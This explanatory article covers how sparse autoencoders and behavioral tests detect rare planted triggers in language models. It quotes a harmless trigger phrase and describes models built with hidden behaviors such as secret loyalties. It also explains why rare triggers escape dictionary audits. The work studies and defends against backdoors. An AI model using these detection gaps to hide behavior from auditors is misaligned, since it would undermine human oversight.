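# How often a rare trigger must occur before a sparse dictionary learns it, compared with how many tests it takes to see the behavior

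## Sparse dictionaries, rare triggers and behavioral tests

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal activity into a large set of simpler parts, many of which match concepts a person can recognize. Researchers use SAEs to study how models work and to audit them, which means looking for unintended or planted behavior. The more familiar way to audit a model is a behavioral test, in which a tester gives it inputs and judges its outputs. Both methods have trouble with behavior that appears only on rare inputs. Testers can see the behavior only if they try one of those inputs, and an SAE tends to learn a concept only if the concept is common enough in the SAE's training text.

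### Tokens, activations, features and superposition

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes a probability for each token that might come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Researchers also measure text in tokens, so they can express a phrase's rarity as occurrences per million or billion tokens.

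A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for that token, called the activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied small open models including Pythia-70M, in which an activation has 512 numbers. In the larger Pythia-410M, it has 1,024. The activation depends on the preceding text as well as on the token, so the word "bank" gets different vectors in a mortgage contract and a guide to river fishing.

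A single number in the vector usually doesn't stand for one thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron whose output is one number in such a vector. It responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers in the vector, match single concepts better. A feature is a direction that the model uses to represent a concept. On this view, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of features. It might contain a lot of the direction for French text, a little of the one for legal language, and none of nearly all the others. The definition of a feature is still somewhat unsettled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions and adopted one of them only loosely.

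A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model seems to need many more concepts than that. In superposition, the model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles, of which high-dimensional spaces contain a vast number. This causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h, which equals the first feature minus the second. A positive h means that the first is on, and a negative h means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel. If each is on with probability p, independently of the other, that happens with probability p², which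 is a quarter of the time for p = 1/2 and once in 10,000 for p = 1/100.

So rare features are easier to store in superposition. Elhage and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were nearly always on, but kept all five when each was absent 90% of the time. This is a problem for anyone worried about hidden behavior, since a model can store a rare concept alongside everything else.

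### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is meant to undo the packing. The researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the activation at one layer for every token, and trains the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few parts. The researcher doesn't give the SAE a list of concepts. Here x is an activation, a vector of n numbers, and m is the number of units in the SAE, which is usually much larger than n.

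The encoder comes first:

z = ReLU(Wx + a)

Here W is a table of learned weights with m rows and n columns, a is a list of m learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result z holds one number for each of the m units. Each unit's row of W measures how well the activation matches one pattern, and its offset sets how strong the match must be for the unit to fire, meaning that its value is above zero.

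The decoder then builds a reconstruction of x, written x̂:

x̂ = Dz + b

D is a second table of learned weights, with n rows and m columns, and b is a list of n learned offsets. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and these m directions make up the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its unit and adds up the results.

Training adjusts W, a, D and b to make a loss as small as possible, on average, over all the activations in the training text:

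L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the n entries of x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the unit values multiplied by λ, a positive number that the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, an SAE could reconstruct activations well from meaningless mixtures of thousands of units. The penalty makes training favor reconstructions that use few units for each token. The columns of D must also stay at a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and stretching D. Because the loss is an average over tokens, a concept present on one token in ten million directly affects one ten-millionth of the terms in that average.

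Some SAEs enforce sparsity differently. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active units for each token. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues' *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses a penalty based on how many units fire, regardless of how strongly. The basic design has lasted, however. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses an encoder, a decoder and a two-part loss.

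Lieberum and colleagues call the units of an SAE's dictionary latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model itself is supposed to contain. The distinction matters for auditing because a latent may match a feature of the model, only a special case of one, or a blend of several. The number of latents, m, is the SAE's width. Widths in Gemma Scope run from about 16,000 to about a million. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Researchers choose these widths, so a dictionary with 34 million latents is no evidence that the model has 34 million features, as Shi and colleagues stress.

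Some latents stop firing during training, and a latent that never fires gets little or no signal to learn from. Researchers call these latents dead and the rest alive. In practice, they test for dead latents on a large sample, and Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire on any of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents in their smallest SAE were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million of the largest SAE's 34 million latents alive. Better training prevents much of this loss. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents when they took no precautions, and only 7% in a 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 when they did. The number of alive latents is therefore a better measure of a dictionary's real size than its width.

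### Two ways to look for a hidden trigger

A trigger is an input pattern that switches a model into a particular behavior. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies a harmless example in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models. If an English prompt ends with *Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat*, the model continues in French, and a different three-word phrase makes it continue in German. Someone who did not know the phrases could use the model for a long time without discovering this behavior. A malicious developer could attach harmful behavior to a phrase in the same way, or use a topic or a kind of user as the trigger.

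Triggers do not always work. The response rate, e, is the probability that the model shows the behavior when the trigger is present. It reaches 99% in Gaperon but may be lower elsewhere.

A behavioral test uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The tester collects or writes inputs, runs the model on them, and has a person or another model judge the outputs. The judge can also fail, so the result depends on a second probability, the judge hit rate r, which is the chance that the judge recognizes the behavior when it occurs. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. To check that the planting had worked, they ran each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behavior and had a language model score every response from 0 to 10, counting a 5 or more as a hit. The resulting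 percentage reflects both e and r, since a miss can mean that the model didn't show the behavior or that the judge didn't recognize it. These testers also knew what they were looking for, whereas an auditor who doesn't know has to hope that the inputs include the trigger.

In a dictionary audit, the auditor trains an SAE on the model's activations, labels the latents, and reads the labels for anything suspicious, such as a latent that fires only on one odd phrase. With millions of latents, labeling has to be automatic. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues use, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description, then uses the description to predict where the latent will fire in other passages. The label is scored by how accurate those predictions are. Labeling therefore also requires passages on which the latent fires, and someone has to find them if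 it fires very rarely.

Sparse dictionaries are attractive because the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs often do worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts the researcher can already name, but can list concepts that nobody thought to name. A hidden trigger is clearly one of these unnamed concepts.

So far the direct comparison favors testing, although it is weak evidence about rare triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent various tools and measured how often it identified the planted behavior. With ordinary chat access alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%, while SAE latents helped little on any type of model. But the agent saw only the latents that fired on 50 generic prompts, and a latent for a rare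 trigger would not have fired on any of them. Several of the behaviors, such as flattery and self-promotion, were also easy to encounter because they show up in ordinary answers.

### Frequency, occurrences and the number a method needs

Suppose a trigger appears, on average, once in 10 million tokens, both in the text used to train an SAE and in the inputs used for testing. In practice the two rates could differ, since a planted phrase might be common in the training text and absent from the test inputs, or the reverse. Three quantities are easy to confuse here.

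The trigger's frequency is one in 10 million. This is a property of the text, so it doesn't depend on how much of the text anyone reads.

On average, this trigger would occur about 400 times in the training data of a Gemma Scope SAE trained on 4 billion tokens, and about 1,600 times for one trained on 16 billion. It would most likely not occur at all in a test with 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, which covers a million tokens. Roughly 37% of 10-million-token samples would not contain it. A latent that fired on every occurrence of this trigger, and on nothing else, would therefore have a better than one-in-three chance of looking dead in the 10-million-token check that Templeton and colleagues used.

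Finally, methods differ in how many occurrences they need to reveal the trigger. A test may need only one, if the model responds and the judge notices. A dictionary needs k occurrences, where k is the number of times a concept must appear in the SAE's training text before a latent for it forms. Templeton and colleagues found that their dictionaries mostly lacked latents for concepts below a certain frequency, which suggests that k is well above one, but k is not fixed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that matched Gemma Scope SAEs at detecting a set of known concepts after about 6 million tokens instead of 8 billion. The example trigger would probably not occur even once in 6 million tokens, so the saving they measured must come from more common concepts.

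Coverage is the share of a model's possible triggers and behaviors that a method would reveal. If a test needs one occurrence of a trigger and a dictionary needs thousands, the dictionary probably covers less when the samples are the same size. But the samples are seldom equal, because SAE training runs take in billions of tokens, whereas a tester has to generate and judge an output for every input. A single occurrence is also enough for a test only when e and r are close to one. If the model responds to the trigger one time in a hundred, a tester may need a hundred occurrences or more, while the SAE can learn from every activation in which the model registers the trigger, whether or not the behavior follows.

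If the trigger appears in neither sample, the test misses it. The dictionary may miss it too, but a latent that formed on other text can still fire on the trigger. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary without a latent for New York City could still identify it by combining one for large non-capital cities with another for places in New York State. Antoun and colleagues tested a similar case by training SAEs on text from which they had removed the Gaperon triggers. They scored latents by F1, which approaches 1 only if a latent fires on nearly all the triggered prompts and almost nothing else. At one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best latent reached 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one. At a later layer, the best French score was 0.17. Even the high scores somewhat overstate how well an audit would do, because the researchers found these latents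 by running prompts that contained the trigger. An auditor who did not know the phrase would have had to pick out the same latents by their labels alone.

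## How common a concept must be before a dictionary has a feature for it

The most detailed evidence comes from part of Templeton and colleagues' study of Claude 3 Sonnet, published by Anthropic in May 2024. They chose families of concepts, checked which ones had latents in their three SAEs, and compared the results with how often each concept appeared in text. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the pattern was regular enough to give a rule of thumb.

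### Looking for missing concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

All three SAEs were trained on activations from the model's middle layer. Their training data resembled part of Sonnet's own but included no images or conversations in the format Anthropic uses to train Claude as an assistant. Each SAE made one pass through its data. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The remaining variation, up to 35%, could reflect many concepts that the dictionaries lacked.

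To check for a concept, the researchers gave Sonnet a short prompt that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether any of the five explanations identified the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th century physicists and "especially" Feynman barely counted, while one that mentioned such physicists "such as" Feynman did not.

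This test can err in both directions. It misses a latent that ranks sixth or that Sonnet describes badly, and it counts a latent that covers only part of the concept.

When asked, Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. So even a very large dictionary can lack a latent for something the model has learned. The SAE may not be the cause of every gap, since Sonnet might be able to recite a borough's name without having a separate direction for it at the middle layer.

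Frequency explained much of the difference between concepts that had latents and those that didn't. Chemical elements that came up often in the text almost always had a latent, and elements that came up rarely or not at all did not have one. To measure this more carefully, the researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They favored words with few other meanings and made sure the frequencies varied widely. The frequency at which latents started to appear was roughly the same in all four categories.

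### One over the number of alive latents

A dictionary's frequency floor is the frequency at which a concept has an even chance of having a latent. In all three SAEs, the floor was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of alive latents. Dead latents make a large difference to this calculation:

| Width | Dead latents | Alive latents (N) | 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million | one in 1.0 million tokens |
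| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million | one in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million | one in 12 million tokens |

The largest SAE is 32 times as wide as the smallest, but its floor is only about 11 times lower.

The chance that a dictionary has a latent for a concept rises gradually as the concept becomes more common, so some concepts below the floor have latents and some above it do not. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by N, the results for the three SAEs fell roughly on one S-shaped curve. A trigger that appears once in 10 million tokens would have slightly better than even odds of having a latent in the largest dictionary, and poor odds in the other two.

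Fewer than 300 latents fire per token and about 12 million are alive, so the average latent fires on at most one token in 39,000. Concepts at the 1/N floor are around 300 times rarer than that.

The researchers tentatively link the floor near 1/N to Zipf's law, a pattern in many collections where the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. Suppose concepts follow this law, the most common concept is present on nearly every token, and the N latents go to the N most common concepts, as in the allocation model of *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025). The rarest concept with a latent is then the Nth, and its frequency is slightly below 1/N. If frequencies fell off faster, for example as 1/n², the same dictionary would have latents for concepts with frequencies as low as about 1/N². The rule may therefore depend on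 the kind of text, and an SAE trained only on computer code might have quite a different floor.

Templeton and colleagues also extended the rule to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They would expect to need on the order of a billion alive latents before one of them uniquely represented it, about 85 times as many as they had. Each latent needs a row of weights in the encoder and a column in the decoder. Even for a small model like Pythia-410M, whose activations have 1,024 numbers each, a billion latents would take about 2 trillion weights, roughly 5,000 times as many as the model has. The researchers thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features. They expected that finding them all, at every layer, would take much more computation than training Sonnet had, unless someone found far more efficient methods.

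### How far to trust the rule

The rule summarizes three SAEs at one layer of one model, and N varies only about 11-fold among them. Extrapolating to a billion latents goes well beyond that range. The measurements of both frequency and N also have problems.

They estimated a concept's frequency by searching a stand-in for the SAE's training text for the concept's name with a space on each side. As they point out, a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb. The search also misses names followed by a comma and mentions in other languages. These misses probably matter more than the false matches, because many of the latents responded to more than the exact name. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, also fired on text about the bridge in Chinese, Russian and Greek. Such a latent had probably learned from more tokens than the search counted.

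A secret phrase has no translations or synonyms, so a search for it would count nearly every occurrence. If searches for ordinary concepts found only a third of the relevant tokens, the real floor would be about 3/N, so a trigger phrase would have to be three times as common as the rule implies. But a trigger might also affect the activations for many tokens after the phrase, which would give the SAE more to learn from. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

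N is also uncertain, at least for the largest SAE, where 12 million may be an undercount. In the 10-million-token check for dead latents, a latent that fired only on a concept at the largest dictionary's floor would look dead about 43% of the time, while one at the smallest dictionary's floor almost never would. Researchers choose an SAE's width but learn N only after training. More text or a better training method might have kept more latents alive, so N partly reflects the training as well as the dictionary's size.

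For planted triggers, the most serious problem is that the SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell which of the two mattered. Sonnet itself may never have formed a clear direction for some of the rarest elements, in which case no SAE could have found them. A developer who plants a trigger, by contrast, may train the model on it thousands of times, even if the phrase hardly ever appears in the text that an auditor later uses to train an SAE. Such a trigger should be easier to find than its rarity in the SAE's text suggests if the floor depends mainly on the model's training, but not if it depends mainly on the SAE's text.

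The evidence suggests that the text used to train an SAE considerably affects which features it learns. The missing London boroughs are one example. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text for each of two embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector. Depending on the pair of collections, between 26% and 59% of the directions in one dictionary had a close match in the other, and features that were common in both collections were more likely to match. The model's training can't explain these differences, because each comparison used the same model. Chance explains some of them, since SAEs also differ when only the random starting point changes.

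Some of the extra latents in larger dictionaries don't go to rarer concepts. The smallest Sonnet dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. But the two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart nearby in the smallest. In Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues found that most latents fired more rarely as width increased, which fits the rule, but they warn that wide SAEs may use the extra latents for frequent combinations of features they already have.

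The embedding-model experiments are more encouraging. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in all five wider SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. The wider SAEs had a similar number of broad features and a longer tail of narrow ones. Together, these results make it fairly safe to say that wider dictionaries have features for rarer concepts, but exactly how common a concept must be is much less certain.

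### From a frequency to a number of occurrences

A concept with frequency f occurs about fT times in a training text of T tokens. A concept at the minimum frequency of 1/N therefore occurs about T/N times.

Templeton and colleagues did not measure k, the number of times a concept must occur before a dictionary learns it. They assumed that k is fixed, which would mean that the amount of training text has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training computation scales with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. If the assumption holds, reaching concepts ten times rarer would therefore take ten times as many latents, ten times as much text and a hundred times as much computation.

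The worked example below uses the training budgets that Lieberum and colleagues published for Gemma Scope. It assumes that every latent is alive and that the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for Gemma 2.

| Width | Training tokens | Occurrences of a concept at the floor (T/N) |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | about 244,000 |
| 32,768 | 8 billion | about 244,000 |
| 65,536 | 8 billion | about 122,000 |
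| 131,072 | 8 billion | about 61,000 |
| 262,144 | 8 billion | about 31,000 |
| 524,288 | 8 billion | about 15,000 |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | about 15,000 |

If a third of the latents in one of these SAEs were dead, its count would be half as large again.

None of these counts is a measured minimum. A concept that occurs 15,000 times in the narrowest SAE's training text has a frequency of about one in 267,000 tokens. That is 16 times below that SAE's floor, so the concept would probably have no latent. With the same 15,000 occurrences, it would have an even chance of getting one in the SAE with 524,288 latents, because the narrow SAE's latents go to more common concepts. The count also changes with the length of the run. Training the 524,288-latent SAE on 16 billion tokens would double T/N to about 31,000 without making any concept harder to learn.

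A concept must be more common than about 1/N for the dictionary to have room for it, and more common than k/T for the training text to contain enough examples of it. The floor is the higher of the two. If the floor is 1/N, we can conclude only that k is at most T/N. So if the rule does hold for Gemma 2, k is at most roughly 15,000 for this kind of training, and it could be 10,000 or 100.

A trigger that appears once in 10 million tokens is about ten times too rare for the widest Gemma Scope SAEs to learn a feature for it, even though it occurs about 1,600 times in their training text. Training on more text of the same kind probably wouldn't help much unless the SAEs also had more latents.

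T/N mostly reflects how researchers divide a computing budget between width and training length. Templeton and colleagues trained their largest Sonnet SAE for the number of steps that their tests predicted would give the lowest loss for the available computation. In those tests, the best width grew somewhat faster with the budget than the best number of steps, so T/N tends to fall as budgets grow. But the loss is an average over all tokens, and a split that minimizes it could leave too few examples of the rarest concepts. If T/N fell below k, the lack of examples would become the limit, and adding latents would help little.

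*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) provides some evidence that extra latents can fail to help when the training data isn't varied enough. It trained each SAE on 128 million tokens in total but varied how many of the activations were distinct, then measured explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. With 1 million distinct activations, each used 128 times, a dictionary with about 64,000 latents scored 0.586 and one with half as many scored 0.587. With 128 million distinct activations, the larger dictionary did slightly better, scoring 0.665 against 0.661.

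In the larger of these dictionaries, a concept with frequency 1/N would occur about 2,000 times under either arrangement. With only 1 million distinct activations, those occurrences would be about 15 distinct examples, each repeated many times. This suggests that k should count distinct occurrences, although explained variance is an average and may be a poor guide to whether any particular rare concept has a latent.

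Training methods also affect k. Vafaii and colleagues' method matched the 524,288-latent Gemma Scope SAEs at detecting known concepts when its T/N was only about 11.

### Changing how often one concept appears

A researcher could measure k directly by fixing the SAE's width and length of training and varying only how often one concept appears in its training data. Planted phrases suit this experiment because the researcher can insert them at any rate.

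Antoun and colleagues trained an SAE on text that contained none of the Gaperon triggers. Some latents still responded to the triggers, so an SAE can sometimes detect a concept that was absent from its training text. But with no examples in that text, the experiment can't show how many would be enough for the SAE to learn a separate latent for the trigger.

Another small check comes from a concept that happens to be rare. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on vectors that CLIP, a model of images and text, computes from bird photographs. The photographs are labeled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape. For each attribute, they found the combination of up to three latents that best matched the labels, then looked at the four photographs on which those latents fired most strongly.

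In a dictionary of 256 latents, this worked for cone-shaped bills and for brown upperparts, with all four photographs showing the attribute. For purple underparts, none of the four did. Klotz and colleagues put this down to the SAE having too little to learn from, since very few of the birds have purple underparts. For orange upperparts, three of the four birds were orange, but on their underparts, so the latents had apparently picked up the color without its location.

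The purple example agrees with the Sonnet results, but it is only one example. Too few latents could explain the failure just as well as too few examples, since a dictionary with 256 latents can't give each of 312 attributes its own. A wider dictionary might have helped, because for this type of SAE the average match between latents and labels kept improving up to 2,048 latents. For two other types, the match peaked at 256 and 512 latents. Their reconstructions of new bird photographs also got worse with width, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to a small and fairly uniform collection. On a more varied set of everyday photographs, reconstruction kept improving as the dictionaries grew.

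## How a dictionary divides limited capacity between common and rare concepts

Past a certain amount of training text, the number of latents limits what an SAE can learn. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* shows this with SAEs for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. A dictionary with about 16,000 latents reached an explained variance of 0.652 with a budget of 640 million tokens. Doubling the budget raised this to 0.653, while doubling the number of latents raised it to 0.680. The researchers' formula for all 96 runs subtracts separate penalties for a small dictionary and too little data, so extra data can't make up for missing latents.

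Michaud, Gorton and McGrath use a simple allocation model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* to work out which concepts a small dictionary leaves out.

### Why common features come first

The allocation model treats training as a way of dividing N latents among the features of a language model. Feature i is present on a fraction fᵢ of tokens and gets nᵢ latents. Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss it causes on the tokens where it is present. If each latent serves only one feature, and different features are at right angles, the losses add up. The average loss per token is then

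L = f₁L₁(n₁) + f₂L₂(n₂) + f₃L₃(n₃) + …, where n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N

and the best dictionary is the one whose division of latents makes this sum smallest. Neither assumption is quite true. Features in superposition are only roughly at right angles, and some latents respond to several features. Michaud and colleagues accept the assumptions because they make the problem solvable.

The simplest features are discrete: they are either absent or present at a fixed strength. In suitable units, a discrete feature with no latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it is present. One latent reconstructs the feature perfectly, so a second doesn't help, and only the sparsity penalty λ remains, which is less than 1 here. A latent for feature i therefore lowers the average loss by fᵢ(1 − λ), where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens on which the feature is present. N latents lower the loss most when they represent the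 N most common features. A latent for a concept found on one token in a thousand lowers the loss 10,000 times as much as a latent for a trigger found on one token in 10 million. Training on more text gives a better estimate of each frequency but doesn't change these reductions or their ranking.

The model also explains why the loss of real SAEs tends to follow a power law as they get wider. Suppose that fᵢ is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), where α is a positive number that sets how quickly frequencies fall. The features without latents are those ranked below the Nth, and their frequencies add up to roughly

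∫ i^−(1+α) di from N to infinity = N^−α / α

The gap between the loss and its minimum is therefore proportional to N^−α, where N is the number of latents. If α is 0.5, a dictionary with four times as many latents halves this gap and learns features that are one-eighth as frequent.

### Features that vary continuously

Some concepts have a range of values. In several language models, the days of the week lie around a circle in activation space, and temperatures lie along a curve. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. An SAE can represent any point on a circle with four latents, two for each of two perpendicular axes. But when Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens of latents, each firing on a shorter arc. On some higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

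A common continuous feature and a rare discrete one compete for latents. Suppose the loss from the continuous feature is n^−β when it has n latents, where β sets how quickly extra latents help. If the feature occurs with frequency f, one more latent reduces the loss by about fβ/n^(1+β). Michaud and colleagues measured a β of roughly 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. At that β, one more latent for a feature present on one token in ten reduces the loss by about 0.005/n^1.05. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, a first latent for a trigger found on one token in 10 million reduces it by about 0.0000001. The trigger's latent becomes the better use of capacity only once the continuous feature has about 30,000 latents.

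The same reasoning gives a general result if every feature has a loss of this form. In the best division, one more latent saves the same amount wherever it goes, so fᵢ/nᵢ^(1+β) is equal for all features that have latents. This makes nᵢ proportional to 1/i^γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β). Let D be the number of features that get any latents at all. The rarest of them has about one latent, so nᵢ is about (D/i)^γ, and adding these up must give N:

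N ≈ D^γ (1 + 1/2^γ + 1/3^γ + … + 1/D^γ)

If α is less than β, then γ is less than 1, so the sum in brackets grows in proportion to D^(1−γ). N is then proportional to D, so a dictionary with twice as many latents finds about twice as many features.

If β is less than α, γ is greater than 1 and the sum in brackets approaches a constant. N is then proportional to D^γ, so D is proportional to N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents learns only five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological because the share of latents that lead to new features shrinks toward zero. This would not be apparent from the loss, which still follows a power law, now N^−β.

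A single continuous feature can cause the problem. In one of their simulations, only the most common feature was continuous, and the frequencies of the rest fell off with α = 0.5. When β was far below α, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million or so all went to the continuous feature. The rarest feature it found was about 190 times as common as the rarest one it would have found if every feature had been discrete.

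### Whether real SAEs have this problem

Michaud and colleagues leave this open because nobody knows α or β for a real language model. They estimate α at 0.07 and 0.34 from how fast language models improve with size, but this relies on the speculative idea that features are as common as the skills a model learns. They also sorted Gemma Scope latents by how often they fire and found that the rates fell with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, which they read as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. In their own formula, however, that exponent is 1 + α, which would make α negative over the range they measured. Firing rates are also a poor guide to α because a latent that covers a small part of a common feature fires rarely, so the pathological regime would itself distort the curve.

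The paper's best evidence that real SAEs avoid the problem comes from toy data. In the circle experiment, every point was the same distance from the center. In a language model, a feature can also vary in strength, which moves the point toward or away from the center. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at roughly two latents per dimension. If real features behave like this, even a very common continuous feature would take only a few latents.

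Studies of real models differ on how efficiently dictionaries use latents to represent a concept. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. Counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve in about six dimensions, and ten latents in a dictionary of 10 million cover it. Dictionaries of three sizes covered the curve in nearly the same way, although some latents also split by line width. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found more waste in Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAEs spread concepts such as years, colors and temperatures over considerably more latents than each concept has dimensions. They did not measure whether this left rarer concepts with fewer latents.

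The Claude 3 Sonnet results also don't show which regime applies. In the allocation model, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as 1/N^(1+α) in the benign regime and as 1/N^(1+β) in the pathological one. In Sonnet, this frequency fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, so the exponent must be close to 1. That fits a benign regime with α near 0.07 and a pathological regime with β near 0.05 equally well. The results do count against a benign regime with α = 0.5, which predicts about a 36-fold fall from the smallest dictionary to the largest. The observed fall was about 11-fold.

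In the pathological regime, the floor still falls as dictionaries grow, but much more slowly than we would otherwise expect when frequencies drop off steeply.

### Dark matter and the error that SAEs leave

In the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argued that most of a model's features might be too rare for any dictionary to find. An SAE with 13 million features had found features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude can also give information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He guessed that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Features for memorized passages could be rarer still. He called these unseen features a kind of dark matter and thought they might not be found without a breakthrough.

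The argument relies on a count of concepts the model has learned, but the model may not need a separate feature for each one. It could represent a coffee shop with features for coffee, small businesses and a particular street. The hundredfold estimate therefore depends on a guess about how the model represents these concepts, and Anthropic presented the update as preliminary thoughts.

Later research used "dark matter" for something measurable, the difference between an activation and its reconstruction. Shi and colleagues warn that the literature now uses the term for several quantities that are not interchangeable. The most detailed study of the reconstruction error, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), examined 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. It tested how well a linear formula, which uses only weighted sums of the numbers in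 the activation, could predict the error. If a feature has no latent, its direction is missing from every reconstruction that needs it, and a linear formula can roughly recover the missing part from the activation. The SAE's mistakes on features it has learned should be harder to predict this way, because the SAE is not linear.

About half of the error was linearly predictable, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. At the middle layers, increasing SAE width at the same sparsity reduced the predictable error but left the unpredictable error about the same. Since wider SAEs learn more features, Engels and colleagues concluded that the missing features are mostly in the predictable part. Their projections also suggest that some predictable error would remain at any width, so missing features can't account for all of it.

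Two other results weakly support this reading. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the predictable and unpredictable parts of one Gemma SAE's error. These left 54% and 59% of the variation unexplained, respectively, and the latents for the predictable part were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The specialized SAEs left less error on that text, and less of that error was linearly predictable, as we would expect if they had learned clinical features that Gemma Scope lacked.

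The method recovered the right amounts of each kind of error in artificial data built from an SAE's own latents, but failed on data built from random directions. The accuracy of its error split therefore depends on real features being arranged much like the ones SAEs have already found.

The size of the error is a poor guide to how many rare features are missing. Suppose that all features are discrete and equally strong, and that a dictionary has latents for the million most common. If α is 0.07, the missing features account for about 37% of the total variation. If α is 0.5, they account for less than 0.1%. The Sonnet SAEs left up to 35% of the variation unexplained, so missing features could account for nearly all of that error or almost none of it.

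If a trigger is present on one token in 10 million and is no stronger than other features, an SAE could miss it completely with no visible change in explained variance. An SAE can also explain most of the variance while missing much more than one trigger. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance, because nearly all of it lay along a single direction. They left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. In a synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs explained 71% of the variance but found at most 43% of the true features, mainly the common ones.

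### Representing a concept with several latents

The main reply to these worries is that several latents can together identify a concept that has no latent of its own, as in the New York City example from Templeton and colleagues. If this usually works, a dictionary could cover far more concepts than it has latents, and the frequency floor would matter much less.

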